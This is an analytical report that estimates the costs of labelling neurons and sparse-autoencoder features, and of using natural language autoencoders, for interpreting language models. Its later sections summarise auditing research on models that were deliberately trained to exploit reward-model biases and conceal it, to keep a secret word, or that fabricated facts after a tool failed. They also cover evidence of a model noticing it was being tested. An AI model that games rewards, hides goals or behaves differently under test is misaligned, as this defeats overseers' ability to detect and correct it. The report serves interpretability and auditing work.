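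Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, find which output tokens a feature makes more likely by multiplying its decoder direction by the matrix that turns the model's final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. For example, one feature in layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". Multiplying the encoder direction by the input embeddings shows which input tokens activate the feature. The method uses no excerpts or explainer. With the vocabulary of 256,000 tokens usually given for Gemma 2, both multiplications would take about half a minute of A100 time per million features, which costs almost nothing.

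The method works only for features with a clear connection to particular tokens. Liu and Deng counted a feature as connected if its top ten tokens were similar in spelling and meaning and its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. About 24 percent of features in the 2B model and 26 percent in the 9B model qualified. These shares depend on cut-offs they chose, though Llama-3-70B largely agreed with the classification. They also removed some of the qualifying features while the model ran. In 88 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the layer, this changed the score of the feature's top token more than removing a comparable feature that didn't qualify. Lists of tokens are harder to search than sentences, but for these features they provide evidence about the model's output that detection and fuzzing don't.

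### A more expensive way

In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) spend more on each feature to test its description while writing it. OpenAI's GPT-5 proposes several descriptions from the top ten excerpts, then writes new sentences that should activate the feature if a description is right. The researchers run these sentences through the model under study, and GPT-5 uses the measured activations to accept, reject or refine each description.

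Testing a feature on additional examples can correct a description that is too broad. Neuronpedia's label for one Qwen3-4B feature was negative contractions with "n't". When GPT-5 tested "won't" and "don't", the feature stayed inactive, so the final description mentions only "can't". A label written from the top excerpts alone could easily miss this, because those excerpts don't show where the feature is inactive.

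Han and colleagues measured the quality of each description by having a language model write sentences from it and calculating the share that activated the feature at least half as strongly as the strongest known excerpt. In layer 7 of Gemma 2 2B, that share rose from 30 percent with Neuronpedia's method to 80 percent with theirs. Both methods used GPT-5 and the same excerpts, so the gain came from the testing. Scores for predicting activations on existing text improved less, from 0.65 to 0.70. They tested only ten features in each of four layers of three models, so the figures for single layers are rough.

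The method uses about 26,500 tokens per turn, and a feature can take several turns. Han and colleagues give no price, but at GPT-5's launch price of $1.25 per million input tokens, one turn for each of a million features would cost at least $33,000. That is more than 160 times what Paulo and colleagues estimate for writing the descriptions, and over twice the price of running detection and fuzzing. A lab could still afford the method for a few hundred features that matter to an investigation, since each turn costs about 3 cents per feature.

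## Which catalog is cheaper under the same procedure?

The published prices are $0.046 to describe a neuron and $0.0002 to describe a dictionary feature, a 230-fold difference that comes almost entirely from the procedures. Choi and colleagues wrote 25 candidate descriptions for each polarity of a neuron and scored every one. The price from Paulo and colleagues covers one description per feature and no test. At that price, describing all 34 million Gemma Scope features once would cost about $6,800, less than a third of what Choi and colleagues spent on 458,752 neurons.

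The factor of 230 breaks down as follows:

2 polarities × 25 candidates × 3.5 for dearer writing × 1.3 for scoring ≈ 230

Writing one candidate cost 3.5 times as much because the prompts were longer and the fine-tuned explainer cost more per token. Only the factor of 2 is specific to neurons. Under the same procedure, describing a neuron therefore costs twice as much as describing a feature, and the cost of a whole catalog depends on how many units it covers.

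### One formula for both

The computing cost of a catalog is

total = units × polarities × (k × writing cost + k × scoring cost) + training cost

where k is the number of candidates per description, and the writing and scoring costs are for one candidate. Only neurons have two polarities, and only features need training. The formula leaves out the cost of collecting excerpts, which is small for a model of this size.

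The prices reported so far give three procedures to put into it:

| Procedure | k | Writing one candidate | Scoring one candidate | Cost per finished description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unscored pass | 1 | $0.0002 | none | $0.0002 |
| One pass with detection and fuzzing | 1 | $0.0002 | $0.0126 | $0.0128 |
| Best-of-25 with the fine-tuned simulator | 25 | $0.00070 | $0.00023 | $0.0230 |

Running both detection and fuzzing on one description costs as much as 56 scores from the simulator, partly because each test is priced for 100 excerpts, while the simulator was run on only 25.

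Although $0.0002 is too low for Llama 70B, it is about right for a small commercial model. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), a paper from Apple on describing features in a structured notation, works out the cost per feature from token counts. For a standard natural-language method, the prompt has 483 tokens of instructions and examples and about 524 tokens of excerpts, and the answer has 30 tokens. At GPT-4o mini's prices this comes to

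(483 + 524) × $0.15 per million + 30 × $0.60 per million = $0.00017

The other two methods in the paper cost $0.00020 and $0.00021 per description. In 2024, EleutherAI gave a similar price of $160 per million descriptions, or $0.00016 each, with the same model.

### Four catalogs, three procedures

| Catalog | Descriptions | One unscored pass | One pass with detection and fuzzing | Best-of-25 with the simulator |
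|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons of Llama-3.1-8B | 917,504 | $180 | $11,800 | $21,100 |
| Llama Scope, 32K MLP dictionaries | 1,048,576 | $210 | $13,500 | $24,100 |
| All of Llama Scope | 20,971,520 | $4,200 | $269,000 | $483,000 |
| All of Gemma Scope | 33,931,264 | $6,800 | $436,000 | $781,000 |

Only the $21,100 was actually paid. The other eleven amounts are calculated and exclude training costs. The last row counts one sparsity level per dictionary. Its last entry would be $690,000 with the rounder figure of 30 million features that Lieberum and colleagues report.

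For Llama-3.1-8B, the neuron catalog is the cheapest in every column, but it costs only an eighth less than the catalog for the narrow MLP dictionaries. If one in eight of the narrow dictionaries' features were dead and needed no label, the two catalogs would cost the same.

For Gemma 2, the opposite is true, and features are cheaper to describe than neurons. With the layer sizes usually given for the 9B model, it has 42 × 14,336 = 602,112 neurons, and describing both polarities by best-of-25 would cost $27,700. The narrow Gemma Scope dictionaries on its MLP outputs have 688,128 features, which would cost $15,800 to describe. Training those 42 dictionaries would add between about $800 and $6,500, depending on whether they share one pass of the language model, so the features are cheaper even for a lab that has to train them. The result differs from Llama's entirely because each dictionary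 has 16,384 features instead of 32,768.

Labeling the features costs less than labeling the neurons if there are fewer than two features per neuron. In Llama-3.1-8B, that means fewer than 28,672 features per layer, summed over all sites and widths.

### What the table assumes

The last column assumes that a simulator trained on neurons would work equally well on features, which nobody appears to have shown. Transluce lists a separate 8B simulator on Hugging Face, updated in December 2025, whose name contains "features_explain". The lab may have found it better to train a new simulator for features, though a file name is weak evidence. Training a new one would add little to the cost, since the sample descriptions and training runs for the original explainer and simulator cost under $200 by the earlier estimates. Checking that the new scores agree with people's judgments would take staff time,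 which is harder to price.

Simulation scores would not always pick the same description as fuzzing or detection scores. On 800 descriptions of Gemma 2 features, Paulo and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.75 between simulation and fuzzing, but only 0.44 between simulation and detection. They used a prompted Llama 70B as the simulator, and a fine-tuned simulator could give different figures. A lab that chooses candidates by simulation would probably get descriptions that name the right tokens, but it could be less sure that they name the right context.

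For neurons, the assumption about detection and fuzzing is the doubtful one, because both tests need a cut-off for counting a neuron as active. Paulo and colleagues counted only the k most active neurons on each token (this k is different from the number of candidates). Someone using this method on Llama-3.1-8B would have to choose that cut-off, which would affect the result but not the price.

Collecting the excerpts costs more for features because each dictionary's encoder must also run. For all 256 Llama Scope dictionaries, the encoders need about 11 times as much computation per token as the language model itself. At the GPU price Choi and colleagues paid, this would cost about $140 on the smallest plausible version of the text they used (190 million tokens) and about $11,000 on the largest (14.7 billion tokens). Even the higher figure is only 2 percent of the $483,000 cost of describing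 the features by best-of-25.

### Which inputs matter most

The number of candidates and the price per candidate affect neurons and features equally, so they can greatly change the total cost without changing which catalog is cheaper to label. The calculations below start from the $24,100 for the narrow MLP dictionaries in Llama Scope and change one input at a time.

| Change | New cost | Factor |
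|---|---|---|
| 1 candidate instead of 25 | $970 | ÷ 25 |
| 5 candidates instead of 25 | $4,800 | ÷ 5 |
| Detection and fuzzing for all 25 candidates, instead of the simulator | $350,000 | × 14.5 |
| An explainer that costs 17 times as much | $310,000 | × 12.8 |
| 131,072 features per layer instead of 32,768 | $96,600 | × 4 |
| Four positions per layer instead of one | $96,600 | × 4 |
| Two descriptions per unit, as for neurons | $48,300 | × 2 |

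The scoring method has the widest range because its cost is multiplied by k. A lab that wants many candidates and the more demanding checks could choose the winners with the simulator and run detection and fuzzing only on those, for about $37,400 instead of $350,000.

The factor of 17 for the explainer is the ratio of GPT-4o's price to GPT-4o mini's in *Semantic Regexes*. The paper also compares the two models on 520 GPT-2 features, using each as both explainer and judge. For the standard natural-language method, average detection scores were 0.86 with either model, and fuzzing scores were 0.89 with GPT-4o mini and 0.85 with GPT-4o. Because the judge changed along with the explainer, GPT-4o may have written better descriptions but scored them more strictly. Still, these scores don't justify paying 17 times as much for a million descriptions.

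*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues with a strong model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to interpret 540 features from dictionaries for Llama 3.2 1B. Writing the descriptions cost about $5 and scoring them about $45, for a total of $0.093 per feature. This is seven times the price of a tested description in the table above. At this rate, the narrow MLP dictionaries would cost $97,000 and Gemma Scope $3.1 million. The higher rate adds little to the total for 540 features, so the price of a small study is a poor guide to the cost of a catalog.

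The number of candidates is easier to reduce, because the first few bring most of the improvement. Each new candidate can also respond to the failures of the last. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had a language model write a description and then revise it in up to four rounds. For each description, the model wrote 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, and ran them through the model under study. The original and its revisions were then ranked using seven measures, including detection and fuzzing.

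A revision came first for 64 percent of 1,600 features with GPT-4o mini, 79 percent of 300 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 percent of 60 with Claude 4 Sonnet. In the examples shown, each feature had one original description and four revisions, one from each round. If all five were equally good on average, a revision would come first 80 percent of the time by chance. GPT-4o mini's revisions came first less often than that, and the other two models roughly matched it. Some runs may have stopped before the fourth round, which would lower the share expected by chance. Even so, most of the benefit could come from having several descriptions to choose from, which a lab can get more simply by increasing k.

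Dictionary width, the number of sites and neuron polarity are the inputs that can change which catalog is cheaper. Polarity can only halve the cost of describing the neurons, if a lab describes just one side of each. Width and the number of sites multiply together, and in Llama Scope they account for the entire factor of 20 between the narrow MLP dictionaries and the full set.

### When training costs more than labeling

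The training cost per feature is the same for narrow and wide dictionaries if they process the same amount of text. With 8 billion tokens, Llama-3.1-8B's activation vectors of 4,096 numbers and the GPU speed and price assumed earlier, it is

12 × 4,096 × 8 × 10⁹ ≈ 3.9 × 10¹⁴ operations ≈ $0.0016 per feature

Training a feature costs about eight times as much as an unscored description, an eighth as much as a description tested with detection and fuzzing, and a fifteenth as much as the best of 25 descriptions. Training therefore costs more than labeling only when the descriptions are unscored. Even two candidate descriptions per feature, each scored by the simulator, cost more than training the feature.

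The following totals include training. The Llama Scope totals assume 8 billion training tokens and a single pass of the language model to supply activations for all the dictionaries. The Gemma Scope row uses the published training total, which covers every sparsity level, although the labels cover only one level.

| Catalog | Training | Total with one unscored pass | Total with detection and fuzzing | Total with best-of-25 |
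|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons of Llama-3.1-8B | $0 | $180 | $11,800 | $21,100 |
| Llama Scope, 32K MLP dictionaries | $2,100 | $2,400 | $15,600 | $26,300 |
| All of Llama Scope | $33,300 | $37,500 | $303,000 | $516,000 |
| All of Gemma Scope | $251,000 | $258,000 | $687,000 | $1,030,000 |

Choi and colleagues give the computing needed to train dictionaries as one reason to describe neurons instead. This reason is weaker the more a lab spends on labels. The narrow MLP dictionaries cost 13 times as much as the neurons with unscored labels, but only about a quarter more with best-of-25, where training is just 8 percent of the total. If each layer's dictionary needed a separate pass of the language model, training would cost up to $9,800 and the total would rise to about $33,900, which would widen the neurons' advantage.

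Anyone who downloads Llama Scope or Gemma Scope avoids the training cost, because Fudan University's group and Google DeepMind have already trained the dictionaries. The earlier table, which excludes training costs, is the correct one for that person. The saving doesn't carry over to the next model, which will need newly trained dictionaries.

### The same work at 2026 prices

Most of these prices date from 2024. The next table uses GPT-6 Luna as the explainer in all three procedures and as the scorer for detection and fuzzing. In September 2026, Luna cost $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. The table keeps the original projects' token counts, with about 1,680 input tokens for an unscored description.

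| Catalog | One unscored pass | One pass with detection and fuzzing | Best-of-25 with the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons of Llama-3.1-8B | $170 | $3,800 | $10,600 |
| Llama Scope, 32K MLP dictionaries | $190 | $4,300 | $12,100 |
| All of Llama Scope | $3,800 | $85,700 | $241,000 |
| All of Gemma Scope | $6,200 | $139,000 | $390,000 |

The price of an unscored pass hardly changes, since the 2024 estimate was already low for the length of the prompt. Detection and fuzzing become about 70 percent cheaper because Luna costs less than a third as much per input token as the Llama 70B service in the original price table. Much of this saving was already available in July 2024. At the GPT-4o mini prices EleutherAI listed then, two tests of 20 prompts each would have cost about $5,000 per million features instead of $12,600.

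The cost of best-of-25 falls by half, and scoring now makes up almost half of the new total. The table still uses the 2024 price of $1.79 per A100 hour for the simulator, because GPU rents vary by provider and contract. Every 10 cents off that price would save $289 on the neurons and about $10,700 on Gemma Scope. A newer GPU may well cost more per hour and still score each description for less.

These savings depend on Luna answering without reasoning first. Providers generally charge for reasoning tokens, and 500 of them per description would add $0.00025, more than the table lists for the whole description. Luna would also need testing as a scorer before its scores could be compared with the old ones. Without fine-tuning, it might need three times as many candidates, as the ordinary GPT-4o mini did. Choosing the best of 75 candidates for each neuron would then cost about $31,700, more than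 the original bill.

### Larger models

The explainer and the simulator take only text and activations as input, so describing a neuron in a bigger model need not cost more. At the original price of $0.023 per polarity, the cost of a neuron catalog is proportional to the number of neurons.

The table below adds a hypothetical feature catalog for each model, with one dictionary per layer at a single site. Each dictionary has eight times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, as in He and colleagues' narrow dictionaries. The training costs assume 8 billion tokens and one shared pass of the language model. All the amounts except the first neuron bill are calculated.

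| Model | Neurons, both polarities | Features | Labeling the features | Training the dictionaries | Feature catalog in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | $21,100 | 1,048,576 | $24,100 | $2,100 | $26,300 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | $106,000 | 5,242,880 | $121,000 | $20,900 | $142,000 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | $309,000 | 16,515,072 | $380,000 | $129,000 | $509,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | $1,408,000 | 3,497,984 | $80,500 | $11,900 | $92,500 |

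Within the Llama family, the neuron catalog becomes cheaper relative to the feature catalog as the models grow, mainly because longer activation vectors make each feature more expensive to train. The feature catalog costs about 24 percent more than the neuron catalog for the 8B model, 34 percent more for the 70B model and 65 percent more for the 405B model. Sharing the language model's pass among dictionaries also becomes essential. If each of the 405B model's 126 dictionaries needed its own pass, through half the model on average, those passes alone would cost $1.6 million.

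In DeepSeek-V3, describing features is about 15 times cheaper than describing neurons, because the model's 30 million neurons all write into a residual stream with only 7,168 numbers per token. A dictionary trained on the stream or on the combined MLP output doesn't have to grow with the number of experts. This estimate uses 57,344 features per layer, and a lab might find that it needs many more to represent the model well. It could make the dictionaries 15 times as wide before describing the features cost as much as describing the neurons.

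Several things could raise the cost per unit in larger models. The most predictable is collecting excerpts, because the model under study has to process the text. Processing 14.7 billion tokens would cost about $1,000 with the 8B model, $8,000 with the 70B model and $47,000 with the 405B model, where it would add 15 percent to the cost of describing the neurons. In DeepSeek-V3, the experts' neurons would each process as many tokens only if the model read 32 times as much text. Assuming the usual figure of 37 billion active parameters, this would cost about $138,000, or 10 percent of the cost of describing that model's neurons.

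Longer excerpts would affect the cost more. Paulo and colleagues expect their 32-token excerpts to miss features that depend on longer passages, but say longer excerpts would require either showing fewer of them or paying for a much more powerful explainer. If units in larger models depend on more context, every prompt will need longer excerpts. Quadrupling the length of Choi and colleagues' excerpts would roughly triple the cost of both writing and scoring explanations.

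The units may also become harder to describe. Paulo and colleagues argue that explaining a feature by what activates it means approximating all the computation that leads to it, which may be difficult when the model under study is very capable. A small explainer could then fail to produce a good description however many candidates it generated, and a small simulator might not predict activations accurately even from a good description. Replacing the 8B simulator with a 70B one would raise the scoring cost about ninefold. For the neurons of Llama-3.1-70B, the total would rise from $106,000 to about $305,000, or from $0.046 to $0.13 per neuron.

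Paulo and colleagues suggest that describing a feature's effect on the output could avoid some of this difficulty, because the effect may be simple even when what activates the feature is not. But each test of such a description requires running the model under study, so tests would take more compute for larger models. Detection, fuzzing and simulation need that model only once, to record the activations.

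## What does a larger or complete catalog buy?

A cheaper catalog saves money only if it serves its purpose. In tests by Paulo and colleagues, descriptions of dictionary features scored much higher than descriptions of neurons, but when Arora and colleagues looked for the units behind a particular behavior, neurons did about as well as features. Which result matters more depends on how the catalog will be used, and many uses need only a small part of it.

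### Description scores for neurons and features

Paulo and colleagues ran neurons and features through the same pipeline, counting only the 32 or 256 most active neurons on each token. The table gives median scores, on which guessing would get about 0.5.

| Units described | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, dictionaries with 131,072 features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B, dictionaries with 16,384 features | 0.73 | 0.70 |
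| Gemma 2 9B, top 32 neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 256 neurons | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 262,000 features, residual stream | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 262,000 features, MLP output | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 32 neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 256 neurons | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Untrained dictionary with random weights | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Random descriptions | 0.51 | 0.51 |

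The Llama neurons did no better than an untrained dictionary. Three quarters of them scored 0.62 or less on fuzzing, even with only the top 32 counted, while three quarters of the residual-stream features scored 0.71 or more.

The gap is large, but the test may have put neurons at a disadvantage. Paulo and colleagues don't say whether they used the coordinates of the MLP's hidden layer or of its output, and output coordinates make much worse units. They also don't mention describing the two polarities separately. And they wrote one description per unit, whereas Transluce chose the best of 25. More candidates would presumably help features too, so it is hard to guess how much of the gap would remain.

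A fairer comparison would cost about $70 at the prices in the previous section. It would involve writing 25 candidate descriptions for each of 1,000 neuron polarities and 1,000 features, then testing the best one for each with detection and fuzzing.

Wider dictionaries also scored slightly higher. Going from 16,384 to 131,072 features raised the medians for Gemma by 0.03 and 0.04. The choice of explainer mattered at least as much, since the 8B Llama's descriptions scored lower. With tested labels, the 42 wide residual-stream dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B would cost about $70,500, compared with $8,800 for the narrow ones. That is a lot to pay for slightly clearer labels, so the main reason to buy the wide set is that it has entries the narrow one lacks. Features that were never active in the sample still have blank entries and are not counted in the medians.

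### Tracing a behavior to its units

Someone investigating why a model gave a certain answer needs to find the units that caused it, preferably few enough to read. Detection and fuzzing scores can't identify those units. Choi and colleagues gave the cost of training dictionaries as one reason to describe neurons rather than dictionary features. Arora and colleagues later tested whether using neurons makes such investigations harder.

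Arora and colleagues took their subject-verb agreement task from a standard benchmark with four kinds of sentence. Some are simple, like "The parents". Others have a second noun between the subject and the verb, like "The secretaries near the cars", which needs *have*, not *has*. For each kind, they used 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences to find the relevant units and 40 other pairs to test them.

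The measure, m, is the score the model gives the correct verb form minus the score it gives the wrong one. To test a small set of units, called a circuit C, they held all the others at their average values and computed

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m(M) is the preference of the full model and m(∅) is what remains when all units are held at their averages. Suppose the full model prefers the right verb by 4 points, the circuit alone by 3.8, and the model with every unit averaged by 0. Faithfulness is then 0.95. They also did the reverse, averaging only the units in the circuit. If the circuit is complete, the preference should disappear, so the same fraction should come out near 0.

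About 200 neurons came close to the ideal on both measures. A neuron at two different tokens counts as two units, so a five-token sentence has about 2.3 million candidates, and the circuit includes fewer than one in 10,000 of them. Because attention keeps working normally in this test, the circuit shows which neurons matter but doesn't explain how information about the subject reaches the verb's position.

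### The ranking method and the error term

The result depends partly on how Arora and colleagues chose the units. Switching off millions of units one by one would take too long, so they estimated each unit's effect from gradients, which measure how much m changes when an activation changes slightly. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves a unit's activation in steps from its value on the singular sentence to its value on the plural one, and averages the gradient along the way:

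effect ≈ (v − v′) × average of ∂m/∂v

Here v and v′ are the unit's activations on the two sentences. The researchers used ten steps, each requiring its own backward pass through the model. With this method, circuits made of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits made of features.

The difference disappeared with RelP, a method that needs only one backward pass. RelP treats the attention weights, the normalization factors and the nonlinear part of the SiLU as constants when computing gradients. A gated neuron then multiplies two quantities that are each proportional to its input, so its output is quadratic in the input, and multiplying input by gradient gives twice the true activation. RelP halves the gradient at each such multiplication so that the estimated effect doesn't double every time a path goes through an MLP. All the final tests ran on the original model.

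RelP helped neurons more than dictionaries. It slightly improved results for dictionaries on the MLP output and did not improve them for dictionaries on the residual stream. Someone who still used integrated gradients could therefore reasonably conclude that features give smaller circuits than neurons do. But RelP tied for the lowest average error on a separate benchmark that covers whole attention heads and MLPs, so its advantage isn't limited to neurons.

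The competing features came from the narrow Llama Scope dictionaries. The researchers included a dictionary's reconstruction error in a circuit as a single unit whenever its estimated effect was large enough. This favors the dictionaries, because the error is a vector of 4,096 numbers that nobody can label. Neurons matched the dictionaries without this advantage.

Arora and colleagues repeated the test on Gemma 2 2B and 9B with Gemma Scope dictionaries, and neurons were again competitive with features. On the 2B model, they tried dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 features and found no significant difference in circuit size.

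### Beyond grammar

Subject-verb agreement is an easy case, because the model has to carry only one fact, singular or plural, from the subject to the verb. Arora and colleagues also tried 50 questions that require an intermediate step, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, 257 neurons had a large enough effect to be included. Using Transluce's labels, the researchers chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for outputting the name of a capital.

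They then strengthened or weakened each group while the model answered. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in the way one would expect from the labels. Weakening the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. A single neuron in layer 23 could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions. Transluce's catalog describes this neuron as active on "is" in statements about state capitals.

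This shows that some labeled neurons do what their labels imply, but the researchers chose the 23 because their labels made sense. The other 234 also affected the answer. Arora and colleagues say circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they recommend grouping neurons automatically and improving the descriptions.

The agreement task shows why the descriptions need improvement. In "The secretaries near the cars", neuron 12,056 in layer 19 has the largest listed effect at the word "secretaries". Arora and colleagues concluded from the neuron's excerpts that its negative side is active on plural subjects in English, such as "they" and "The most common types". The catalog's label for that side begins "direct references to objects or concepts", so anyone searching the catalog for plurals would probably miss it.

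### Labeling only what someone asks for

The Dallas question involved 257 neurons out of 458,752, which raises the question of whether the rest needed labels. If a model has N units to describe and each description costs c, a full catalog costs

N × c

and describing only the q units that people actually look up costs

q × c

At the same price per description, describing every neuron can never be cheaper than describing only the ones that are needed. At Transluce's $0.023 per description, describing the relevant polarity of 257 neurons costs $5.90. The money for the full catalog would cover the descriptions for about 3,570 investigations of this size, even if no two shared a neuron.

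A lab that labels on request could also afford to spend more on each label. With a higher price c′ per requested label, the two approaches cost the same when

q = N × c / c′

Putting each requested label through five rounds of Han and colleagues' testing, in which GPT-5 checks its own descriptions against new sentences, would cost about $0.17. The break-even point would then be about 124,000 labels, or some 480 investigations of 257 neurons each.

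Labeling on request works only if the excerpts are ready. Processing all the text again for each batch of requests could cost up to $1,040 for Llama-3.1-8B, and at that price 20 batches would cost as much as the full catalog. Storing the 20 strongest excerpts for each polarity, in each of the three parts of Transluce's data, avoids this. They take up about 30 gigabytes, which costs less than a dollar a month to rent. The wait would also be short, because scoring 25 candidates takes about 11 seconds on one A100. So it makes sense to collect excerpts for every unit in advance, whatever a lab decides about labels.

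Neuronpedia already offers labels on request alongside the ones it stores. For dictionaries as large as Gemma Scope's, a mix of the two looks best because testing a label costs much more than writing one. A lab could write labels for every feature and test a label only when someone wants to rely on it.

### Searching by meaning

Labeling units on request works only if the investigator already knows which ones to ask about, usually because they were active on a suspicious answer. Without an example of the behavior, an investigator has to search the labels to find out whether a model has any units for a topic, which requires labeling every unit first.

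*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) presents a tool for this kind of exploration. They took a dictionary of 36,864 features for SmolLM2, a small model, and had GPT-5 mini describe each feature from the 16 excerpts that activate it most strongly. At the price of an unscored label, describing them all costs about $7. They then converted the descriptions into vectors, so that descriptions with similar meanings lie close together, and mapped them at several levels of detail. A user starts from a few broad groups and opens one to see its features.

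One group of 20 features split into programming symbols, placeholder markers and list separators. A punctuation group contained a rare feature active on dashes and list markers. People would be unlikely to search for that feature, and a random sample of labels would probably miss it. The map also makes near-duplicates easy to spot, such as several features whose descriptions all concern arrows and bullets in menus. Marcílio-Jr and Eler demonstrate the tool on examples but don't measure whether people find more with it than with an ordinary search. They also don't score the descriptions, so a feature with a bad label will appear in the wrong part of the map.

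Searching stored excerpts is a partial substitute that needs no labels. A text search for "Puget Sound" would find the neuron for the Pacific Northwest, because the words appear in its excerpts. This would work badly for an abstract topic like deception, since texts that involve deception rarely use the word.

### Ruling things out

A more ambitious reason to label everything is enumerative safety, the hope of listing every feature in a model and checking that none represents something dangerous, such as deceiving the user. Checking only a sample isn't enough, because the sample might miss a dangerous feature.

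Existing catalogs can't support it either. Dictionaries differ between training runs and leave part of the activations unexplained, so a clean list from one run is weak evidence that another run's list would be clean. Neuron catalogs avoid both problems, but they have the gaps described earlier in covering attention and concepts spread over several neurons. Labels can also hide what a feature really does, and if only one in a hundred Gemma Scope labels did so, 340,000 entries would be misleading. A model might also do something dangerous by combining individually harmless features.

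An experiment at Anthropic illustrates the gap. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), AI agents investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. The model had learned from invented documents that reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, share 52 odd preferences, such as liking recipes with chocolate. It then learned to exploit most of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

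In a dictionary trained on general text, the agents found features for individual preferences, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the underlying idea of exploiting a reward model's biases. The agents may have overlooked such a feature, but earlier work on the same model found that dictionaries learn a clear one only if their training text includes the invented documents. An auditor may not have that text, so even a complete list of labels could omit the most important fact about the model.

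### Describing activations without a catalog

The main subject of the same paper is a method that needs no catalog. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both starting as copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, receives a single activation vector in place of a word in its prompt and describes it in English. The other, the reconstructor, reads only that description and tries to reproduce the vector. Training rewards the pair for making the reconstruction ĥ close to the original h. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success as the share of variance explained:

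1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation and E means the average over many activations. A value of 1 is a perfect reconstruction, and always answering with h̄ gives 0.

A plain copy of the model writes nonsense at first because its prompts have never included an activation from a middle layer. The researchers therefore start by training both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation, which brings the share explained to 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises it to 0.6–0.8. In this stage, the verbalizer writes several descriptions and learns from those that allow a better reconstruction.

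For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took 1.5 days on 16 H100 GPUs and raised the share from 0.38 to 0.71. Those 576 GPU hours would cost roughly $1,150 to $2,300 at $2 to $4 an hour, not counting the summaries or the initial training. By the formulas used earlier, it would cost about $1,130 to train a dictionary of 131,072 features for one layer of this model, including the activations. Labeling all the features would add $26 without tests or $1,680 with them. The two methods therefore cost about the same to set up for a single layer.

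Not every user has to bear these costs. Neuronpedia hosts trained autoencoders for open models and links to code for training new ones. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an autoencoder also works on lightly fine-tuned versions of its model without retraining, and that reconstruction quality drops noticeably only for the largest model tested.

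### Paying for every activation

Using an autoencoder takes far more computation than using a dictionary. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation produces 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer conversations impractical. With Gemma 3 27B, one description takes about 19,000 times as much computation as running a 131,072-feature encoder on the same activation. A dictionary that has already been labeled is therefore much better suited to monitoring a model continuously.

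Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to reduce the number of descriptions needed by averaging the activations of neighboring tokens and describing the average. With windows of 16 tokens, a conversation needs a sixteenth as many descriptions. They tested this on Qwen3-8B with two kinds of hidden information. When the model had been trained to keep a word secret, the descriptions revealed the word less often as the windows grew, because the information was concentrated at the start of the answer. When the model made up facts after a tool failed, wider windows revealed the fabrication more often, up to the length of the invented passage. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of information is hidden may therefore not know which window size is best.

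Bazzani and Mossing also found that longer training isn't always worth the money. All their measures improved sharply in the first 100 of 500 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, the autoencoder continued to improve at revealing secret words but got worse at identifying the historical period of a book or a plausible method for a math problem, even though its reconstructions kept improving. They suggest that some information useful to an auditor contributes little to reconstruction, so further training replaces it with information that contributes more.

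### Whether the descriptions are reliable

In the investigation of the misbehaving Haiku model, agents with an autoencoder could identify the root cause without seeing any of the model's training data. Dictionaries didn't reliably help. But the comparison favors the autoencoder, because its two models started as copies of the misbehaving model and so had already learned from the invented documents, while the dictionary was trained only on general text. An auditor could build an autoencoder the same way and gain the same advantage, but this doesn't show that English descriptions are inherently better than features. The autoencoder also didn't significantly increase the number of odd preferences the agents found, and the descriptions from one trained on a later layer didn't mention reward models.

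The descriptions also contain false statements. For a text about a historical dynasty, the verbalizer may name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right even when the details are wrong, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across neighboring tokens. Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by adding a short final stage of training in which another model rewarded true statements and penalized false ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

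Claims about what a model believes are harder to check than claims about the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their autoencoder to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. These signs were more common on test prompts than in ordinary use, and they tended to become rarer when the prompts were rewritten to look more realistic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that the results would look the same if the activations encoded only that a prompt was artificial or formatted like a benchmark. The experiments therefore don't establish that the model believed it was being tested.

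Labels in a catalog can overstate what a unit means in the same way. But a label is meant to hold for every text on which the unit is active, so a lab can test it once on new excerpts and reuse the result. Each description from an autoencoder concerns a single activation, so an auditor has to find separate evidence for every description they want to rely on.

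## What can nonprofit labs afford to release?

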